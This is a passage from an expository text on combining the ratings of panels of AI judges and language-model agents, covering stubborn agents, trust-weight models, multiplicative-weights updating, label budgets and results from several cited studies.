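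In Abedini and colleagues' experiments, the stubborn agent did give reasons, and many agents abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one. They evidently weren't following the better argument, but the experiments don't show whether a bad argument or its constant repetition persuaded them. It would help to compare equally persistent agents, some defending the right answer and some a wrong one. If agents respond to reasons, those defending the right answer should persuade many more of the others.

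Dhayalkar's measurements show which models distinguish true claims from false ones at all. The table gives the average change in the agents' probabilities after an exchange. The starting probabilities were evenly spread, so an agent that only averaged probabilities would show no change on average.

| Model | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.229 | +0.248 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.100 | +0.096 |
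| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.069 | −0.025 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.107 | −0.040 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.050 | −0.084 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.187 | −0.088 |

The two smallest models became more confident in both true and false claims, which looks like indiscriminate agreement. The larger models in the table became more confident in true claims and less confident in false ones. Since the messages contained only another agent's probability, this improvement probably reflects what the larger models already knew rather than an ability to weigh arguments.

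When assertive messages replaced neutral ones in the simulations and everything else stayed the same, the final average probability fell for seven of the eight models. For Gemma-3-4B, it fell from 0.81 to 0.48. An assertive tone can therefore change a group's conclusion without adding any evidence, but it doesn't simply make agents agree with a claim.

Large revisions do not show that a group is moving toward the correct answer either. In Pokharel and Dantu's diagnosis task, Llama revised its opinions the most, but its groups reached the correct diagnosis in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the other two models.

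### Does influence go to the most reliable agent?

None of these experiments lets agents rate one another's reliability, makes some of them stubborn, and measures whose starting opinion gains influence. Abedini and colleagues made one agent stubborn, but in their tests that adjusted trust, the system's owner set it using questions with known answers. Yazici and colleagues wrote the weights into the prompts.

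He and colleagues came closer by estimating trust from how opinions changed in a discussion between five different models, but their estimates were unstable. Using DeGroot's model, they estimated that DeepSeek V3 gave 0.76 of its trust to Qwen2.5, 0.24 to Mistral Large and none to itself. Using Friedkin and Johnsen's model for a discussion where the agents' first opinions stayed in their prompts, they estimated that DeepSeek V3 gave no trust to Qwen2.5, 0.66 to Mistral Large and 0.34 to itself.

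The full sets of estimates imply very different divisions of influence. In DeGroot's model, Mistral Large's starting opinion would have 36% of the long-run influence and Qwen2.5's 32%. In Friedkin and Johnsen's model, Mistral Large's would have more than 99%, because it is the only agent whose estimated stubbornness is more than negligible. Twenty rounds of one discussion are too little data to estimate 25 trust weights reliably. The question was also about a fictional person's character, so it has no correct answer that could be used to measure the agents' reliability.

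A direct test could use judges whose error variances have been measured on items with known correct ratings. The judges would rate one another, and the researchers would turn those ratings into trust weights. They would tell one judge not to revise its rating, then raise each judge's starting rating by one point in turn, repeating the discussion many times. If raising A's starting rating by one point raised the final combined rating by 0.3 on average, A's influence would be 0.3. Running the test with A as the stubborn judge, and again with C, would show whether low ratings from the other judges are enough to limit the influence of a stubborn but unreliable judge.

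## Can outside checks move weight to the most reliable judge?

A judge that never revises can pull a whole panel to its rating, because the other judges keep averaging that rating into their own. Someone outside the panel who knows the correct answers to some past items can prevent this by collecting each judge's rating before any discussion and combining the ratings with weights based on the judges' past errors. With the inverse-variance weights of 0.73, 0.18 and 0.08, the combined rating of the example item is 6.43 whether or not C later revises its 9.

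This works only with the first ratings. Once A and B have drifted to C's 9, every weighted average of the three ratings is 9. We also couldn't tell who is reliable by scoring the final ratings, since all three judges would have the same error.

### Updating weights as outcomes become known

Multiplicative weights is a standard rule for updating weights one item at a time. Every judge starts with the same weight. When the outsider learns the correct answer to an item, they assign each judge a loss, from 0 for a perfect verdict to 1 for the worst. They then multiply each judge's weight by exp(−η × loss) and rescale the weights to sum to 1. The number η determines how much a single mistake matters.

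Take the earlier pass-or-fail example, in which A is right 90% of the time and B and C 60%. A wrong verdict has a loss of 1, and η is 0.1, so each mistake costs a judge about 10% of its weight before rescaling. If the judges make mistakes at exactly these rates, A's weight grows as follows:

| Checked items | Mistakes by A | Mistakes by B and by C | A's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
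| 20 | 2 | 8 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 5 | 20 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 10 | 40 | 0.91 |
| 200 | 20 | 80 | 0.995 |

The rule comes with a guarantee. Suppose that, on each item, the outsider follows one judge chosen at random in proportion to the weights. With N judges and T checked items, the panel's expected total loss exceeds that of its best judge by at most

√(T ln N / 2),

provided that η is √(8 ln N / T). With 5 judges and 1,000 items, η is about 0.11 and the limit is about 28 mistakes, or 0.028 an item. If the best judge makes 100 mistakes, the panel should expect at most about 128. The same guarantee covers a weighted average of numerical ratings if the loss is the squared error, scaled to run from 0 to 1.

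The proof follows the total weight before rescaling. If each judge starts with a weight of 1, the total starts at N. The best judge, with a total loss of L*, ends with a weight of exp(−ηL*), so the final total is at least that large. But every item multiplies the total by at most exp(−ηℓ + η²/8), where ℓ is the panel's expected loss on that item. If L is the sum of these losses, then

exp(−ηL*) ≤ N × exp(−ηL + η²T/8).

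Taking logarithms gives L − L* ≤ ln N / η + ηT / 8. The first term accounts for the extra loss from learning slowly, and the second for the extra loss from overreacting to single items. The stated value of η minimizes their sum.

The guarantee holds for any sequence of mistakes, so the judges don't have to err independently. In the earlier panel of five, three related judges passed the 30% of items that had a subtle flaw, and methods based on agreement rated them as the most accurate. With η at 0.1, the two accurate judges outweigh the other three once the outsider has checked five of the flawed items, which takes about 17 randomly chosen items on average. Poor judges also do little lasting harm, since having 50 judges instead of 5 raises the limit only from 28 to 44 mistakes.

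All this requires outcomes to become known. Some do, as when a developer later runs code that a panel approved, but there may never be an outcome against which to check ratings of kindness. The guarantee also compares the panel only with its best judge. For the numerical ratings of A, B and C, the rule would eventually give A nearly all the weight, and the panel's error variance would be about 1.00. An outsider who used the same outcomes to estimate each judge's error variance could bring the panel's close to 0.73.

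### Trusting one judge from the outside

An outsider who cannot check many items may still have good reason to trust one judge. The full version of EigenTrust uses this kind of knowledge. At each step of the calculation, it keeps a share 1 − a of the weights that the trust matrix produces and gives the remaining share a to members that the outsider trusts:

π = (1 − a) πW + a p,

where p describes how the outsider divides its trust. In the rotating judgeship described earlier, this means that the outsider sometimes takes the position away from the current judge and gives it to a trusted one.

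Suppose that C trusts only itself, while A and B each give it a tenth of their trust. Without outside trust, C's influence is 1. If the outsider resets 20% of the weight to A at each step, C's influence satisfies

π_C = 0.8 × (0.1 × (1 − π_C) + π_C),

so it falls to 0.29. A's rises to 0.53 and B's to 0.19. The next table shows what happens when the outsider chooses a different judge, both with C's original self-trust of 0.6 and with a self-trust of 1.

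| Judge that receives the 20% | C's influence, self-trust 0.6 | Error variance | C's influence, self-trust 1 | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 9.00 |
| A | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 1.15 |
| B | 0.13 | 1.19 | 0.29 | 1.48 |
| C | 0.47 | 2.25 | 1.00 | 9.00 |

When C trusts only itself, even giving outside trust to B, a mediocre judge, removes most of the error. But when all three judges give the others some trust, supporting B makes the panel slightly worse, and supporting C more than doubles the error variance. Outside trust is a good defence against a judge that would otherwise dominate the panel, but a risky way to improve a panel that already works reasonably well. As in the multiplicative-weights rule, the outsider must apply the resulting weights to the first ratings.

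### How many labels does it take?

To choose the right judge, the outsider needs labelled items. Suppose that one judge is right 85% of the time and another 80%. If their errors are independent, the number of items needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 0.05² ≈ 900.

The outsider only has to label the items on which two judges disagree. When the judges agree on a pass-or-fail verdict, they are both right or both wrong, so labeling that item would not show which judge is better.

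| Accuracy of the two judges | Items both must rate | Expected disagreements to label |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 29 | 12 |
| 85% and 80% | 900 | 260 |
| 82% and 80% | 6,000 | 1,900 |

Identifying a much better judge takes few labels, and choosing the worse of two nearly equal judges does little harm. Shared errors reduce the number of labels needed further. If the errors of the 85% and 80% judges had a correlation of 0.4, similar to the averages Kohli measured, about 540 items and 95 labels would be enough. But labelling only the disagreements cannot reveal the mistakes that both judges make, so it can identify the better judge but not establish whether either is reliable.

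The labels may contain mistakes too. Abramowitz and Mattei (2022), in *Distributed Weighting of Experts*, study a checker who never sees the truth and estimates each judge's accuracy from how often the judge agrees with the checker's own verdict. If the checker and the judge err independently, the checker can calculate this estimate using the earlier formula for how often two judges agree.

In their example, five voters are right 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90% of the time. The best weights let the last voter decide alone, so the result is right 90% of the time, compared with 82% for an equal vote. A checker who is right only 60% of the time estimates the accuracies as 52%, 52%, 52%, 54% and 58%. With the resulting weights, the vote is still right 89.8% of the time, because the checker ranks the voters correctly even while underestimating how much they differ.

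That calculation assumes exact rates of agreement with the checker. In a finite sample, a poor checker needs many more items to tell the judges apart. For judges that are right 90% and 60% of the time, the same checker reduces the 30-point gap to 6 points, so detecting it takes about 900 items instead of 29. The checker's errors must also be independent of the judges' errors. A checker related to the three judges that miss subtle flaws would rate them above the two accurate judges.

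Abramowitz and Mattei also prove that averaging the weights from several fallible checkers can give exactly the best weights. This requires the checkers' overestimates and underestimates of each voter's odds of being right to cancel out. Checkers who err as described above cannot meet this condition, because they all rate every voter as closer to guessing than the voter really is.

### Can an AI judge replace most of the labels?

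Developers often try to use fewer labels by having a judge score many answers and correcting the judge's average with a small labelled sample. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2025) that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

The limit depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the truth. If r is the correlation between the two, and the judge can score an unlimited number of unlabelled answers, the correction reduces the labels needed to a share 1 − r² of the original number. Take a model that answers 85 of 100 questions correctly and a judge that gives 85 correct verdicts. The most useful such judge catches all 15 wrong answers and also fails 15 right ones:

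| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 70 | 15 |
| Answer is incorrect | 0 | 15 |

Here r² is 0.41, so 590 labels combined with the judge's verdicts give as precise an estimate as 1,000 labels alone. A judge that passes everything also gives 85 correct verdicts, but they contain no information, so they don't reduce the number of labels needed. Since most of the judges described earlier were lenient, the saving in labels is likely to be well below the limit.

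A more accurate judge can save more labels. If it also caught all the wrong answers but failed only five right ones, 290 labels would be enough. Judges are therefore most useful for evaluating models weaker than themselves and least useful for the newest models, which may be better than any available judge. The same limit applies when a judge checks the pass-or-fail verdicts of another judge at least as accurate as itself.

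### Letting the judges learn whom to trust

Judges can also adjust their trust in one another after learning the truth. Eger (2018), in *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds*, models people who discuss a series of topics and learn the truth about each one afterwards. Everyone then adds a fixed amount to their trust in each person whose opinion was within a set distance of the truth, and rescales their trust weights. On the next topic, they average their opinions repeatedly, as in DeGroot's model.

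If the members are unbiased and independent, the result is a weaker form of inverse-variance weighting. In one of Eger's examples, 60 members have an error variance of 1 and 40 have an error variance of 2. Inverse-variance weighting would give the first group 75% of the weight, but counting how often each member comes close gives it only 60% to 68%, depending on what distance counts as close. If the errors of A, B and C follow a bell curve and only very close ratings count, their weights would approach 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. The combined rating would then have an error variance of 0.89, compared with 0.99 for the original trust matrix and 0.73 for the best weights.

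The result depends on whether members count first or final opinions. After a consensus, either everyone was close to the truth or nobody was, so counting final opinions raises trust in every member by the same amount. The weights then drift towards equality, and equal weights on A, B and C give an error variance of 1.56.

Learned trust does not protect the panel from a judge that never revises its rating. Even C is sometimes close to the truth, so A and B would eventually give it 0.18 of their trust instead of 0.1. If C always kept its rating of 9, repeated averaging would then bring A and B to 9 faster than before.

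Bias causes a different failure. Suppose a panel has 100 unbiased judges whose errors have a standard deviation of 3, and 100 biased judges that rate every item one point too high on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A biased judge comes within a point of the truth 50% of the time, and an unbiased one only 26% of the time. If the panel had just one of each, that would be a sensible reason to prefer the biased one. But with 100 of each, averaging cancels most of the unbiased judges' error and does not remove the others' bias. Weighting judges by how often they come within a point of the truth gives the biased group 66% of the weight, so the panel's ratings are about 0.66 points too high on average. Adding more biased judges would push this towards a full point.

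Eger proves more generally that enough biased members can keep a group far from the truth. The members in the model make this mistake because they assume everyone is unbiased. An outsider with the same record could notice that one group's ratings are always a point too high and subtract that point.

Eger also tested whether people's opinions centre on the truth. More than 100 people answered each of 16 general-knowledge questions, and the median answer was within 10% of the truth for only eight of them.

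### Cutting off untrustworthy members

A judge that never revises its ratings loses its influence if the others ignore it completely. *Learning Trust Over Directed Graphs in Multiagent Systems* (Akgün, Gil and colleagues, 2022) shows how members of a network can learn which others to ignore when some are malicious or faulty. Every time one member sends information to another, the receiver also gets a noisy signal, between 0 and 1, of whether the sender is trustworthy. The signal averages more than one half for trustworthy senders and less than one half for others. The receiver subtracts one half from each signal, adds up the results, and trusts the sender as long as the total is not negative. To assess members it does not hear from directly, it averages the opinions of the senders it trusts.

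If each signal is correct 60% of the time, the chance of still trusting an untrustworthy sender after 100 signals is about 3%. Akgün and colleagues prove that every trustworthy member eventually classifies all the others correctly under three main conditions. The signals are independent, information can travel between any two trustworthy members without passing through an untrustworthy one, and at least one trustworthy member receives signals about each untrustworthy one.

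For a panel of judges, the signals could come from spot checks on items with known answers. But the method only divides members into trustworthy and untrustworthy. If a correct verdict counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0, a judge that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 90% of the time would both pass. The method could remove a judge that is usually wrong, but it would not favour the best of those that remain.

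### Do language models use a track record?

A language model given its peers' track record may not use it. *Epistemic Context Learning* tested this by showing a model two peers' answers to five earlier questions, where one peer was always right and the other always wrong, and then their answers to a new question. After ordinary training, Qwen2.5-3B solved 86.5% of the mathematics problems. When the researchers switched the peers' roles on the new question only, the model's accuracy fell only to 81.1%. A model that relied on the track record would have done much worse, so this one was evidently judging the new answers without it.

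The paper's remedy is to split the task into two stages. In the first, the model sees only the history and writes a profile of each peer's reliability. In the second, it sees the profiles, the new question and the peers' new answers. Smaller models were also rewarded in training for naming the most reliable peer.

The main tests used four peers. In the harder version, one peer always gave the right answer and the other three gave plausible wrong ones. The table shows accuracy on MMLU-Pro when the peers gave their answers without reasoning.

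| Model | Alone | With peers, no history | With peers, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 75.6% | 75.6% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 84.4% | 97.8% |

The gains were smaller when the peers were ordinary models trying to answer correctly. With these peers, Gemini 3 Flash reached 85.6% accuracy using the two stages, the same as it scored alone, perhaps because the strongest peer was another copy of Gemini 3 Flash. The MMLU-Pro test had only 90 questions, so one question changes a score by 1.1 points.

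The history, as the paper defines it, contains the peers' past answers but not the correct answers. The models therefore had to infer which peers had been right, which is easier when one peer is always right than when several are usually right. Adding the correct answers would make the history a true outside check.

Relying on a judge's record also creates a weakness, because the judge's reliability can change. When the researchers repeated the role-switching test with the two-stage method, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40%, because it followed the peer that had been reliable but was now wrong. Multiplicative weights can be slow to correct the same problem. Suppose that A makes 150 fewer mistakes than B over 500 items, and then an update reduces A's accuracy to 50% while B's stays at 60%. A then makes about one more mistake than B every ten items, so B needs about 1,500 more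 items to catch up. Using only recent outcomes shortens this delay but makes the weights less precise.

### Weights for each item, and whether to drop weak judges

A judge's overall record can hide large differences in its reliability across kinds of items. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) use human scores to train a small statistical model for each of ten judges. The model estimates the probability that the judge's score will be close to the human score, based on features such as the text's length, readability and topic. For each new item, their system, Jury-on-Demand, selects the judges with the highest predicted reliability and weights their scores by it.

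One task was to judge whether an answer was grounded in the documents a model had retrieved. The researchers measured agreement with human rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Method | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Plain average of all ten judges | 0.58 |
| Best single judge | 0.63 |
| Fixed weights learned from human scores | 0.65 |
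| Jury-on-Demand | 0.68 |

On this task, fixed weights account for most of the improvement over the plain average. Varying the weights by item adds less, but it helps when a judge has a specific weakness. Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as other judges on short answers but accepted too many ungrounded claims in long ones, and the system rarely selected it for those. The predictions transferred only partly to new subject areas, so a developer who moves to a new kind of text may need new human scores.

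Jury-on-Demand generally did best with five to eight of the ten judges. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) argues that developers with labelled data should usually keep every judge. Li compared full panels of 38 to 174 judges with the most accurate three, five or ten. A second step, calibration, used labelled items to correct each panel's probabilities.

Before calibration, dropping judges clearly helped. On JudgeBench, keeping only the best three raised accuracy from 73.9% to 80.3%. After calibration, the full panel had a lower loss than the smaller panels in 11 of 12 comparisons. The loss was the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the panel gave to the correct answer. On RewardBench 2, the loss was 0.006 for the full panel and 0.013 for the best five judges.

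These results are too good to accept as they stand. On JudgeBench, a plain majority vote was right 70.4% of the time before calibration and 100% afterwards. The calibration used only the share of judges that voted for each answer, which is not enough to identify the 30% of majorities that were wrong. The data probably always coded the correct answer in the same way, so the calibration could learn to pick that code regardless of the votes. If so, the comparison is weak evidence about which panel would do better on new items.

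Li's theoretical argument does not depend on those results. If the outsider knows exactly how the judges' verdicts relate to the truth, adding a judge cannot increase the expected loss, because the outsider can ignore that judge. This holds even for judges that are usually wrong, since their votes get a negative weight.

In the example where A is right 90% of the time and B and C are each right 60% of the time, keeping B and C changes no verdicts but lowers the expected loss from 0.325 to 0.311, because their votes still help estimate how likely A is to be right. The gain is small and assumes the outsider knows all three accuracies. With few labels, errors in estimating the accuracies could easily cancel the gain, so a developer should compare the full and reduced panels on labelled items not used to set the weights.
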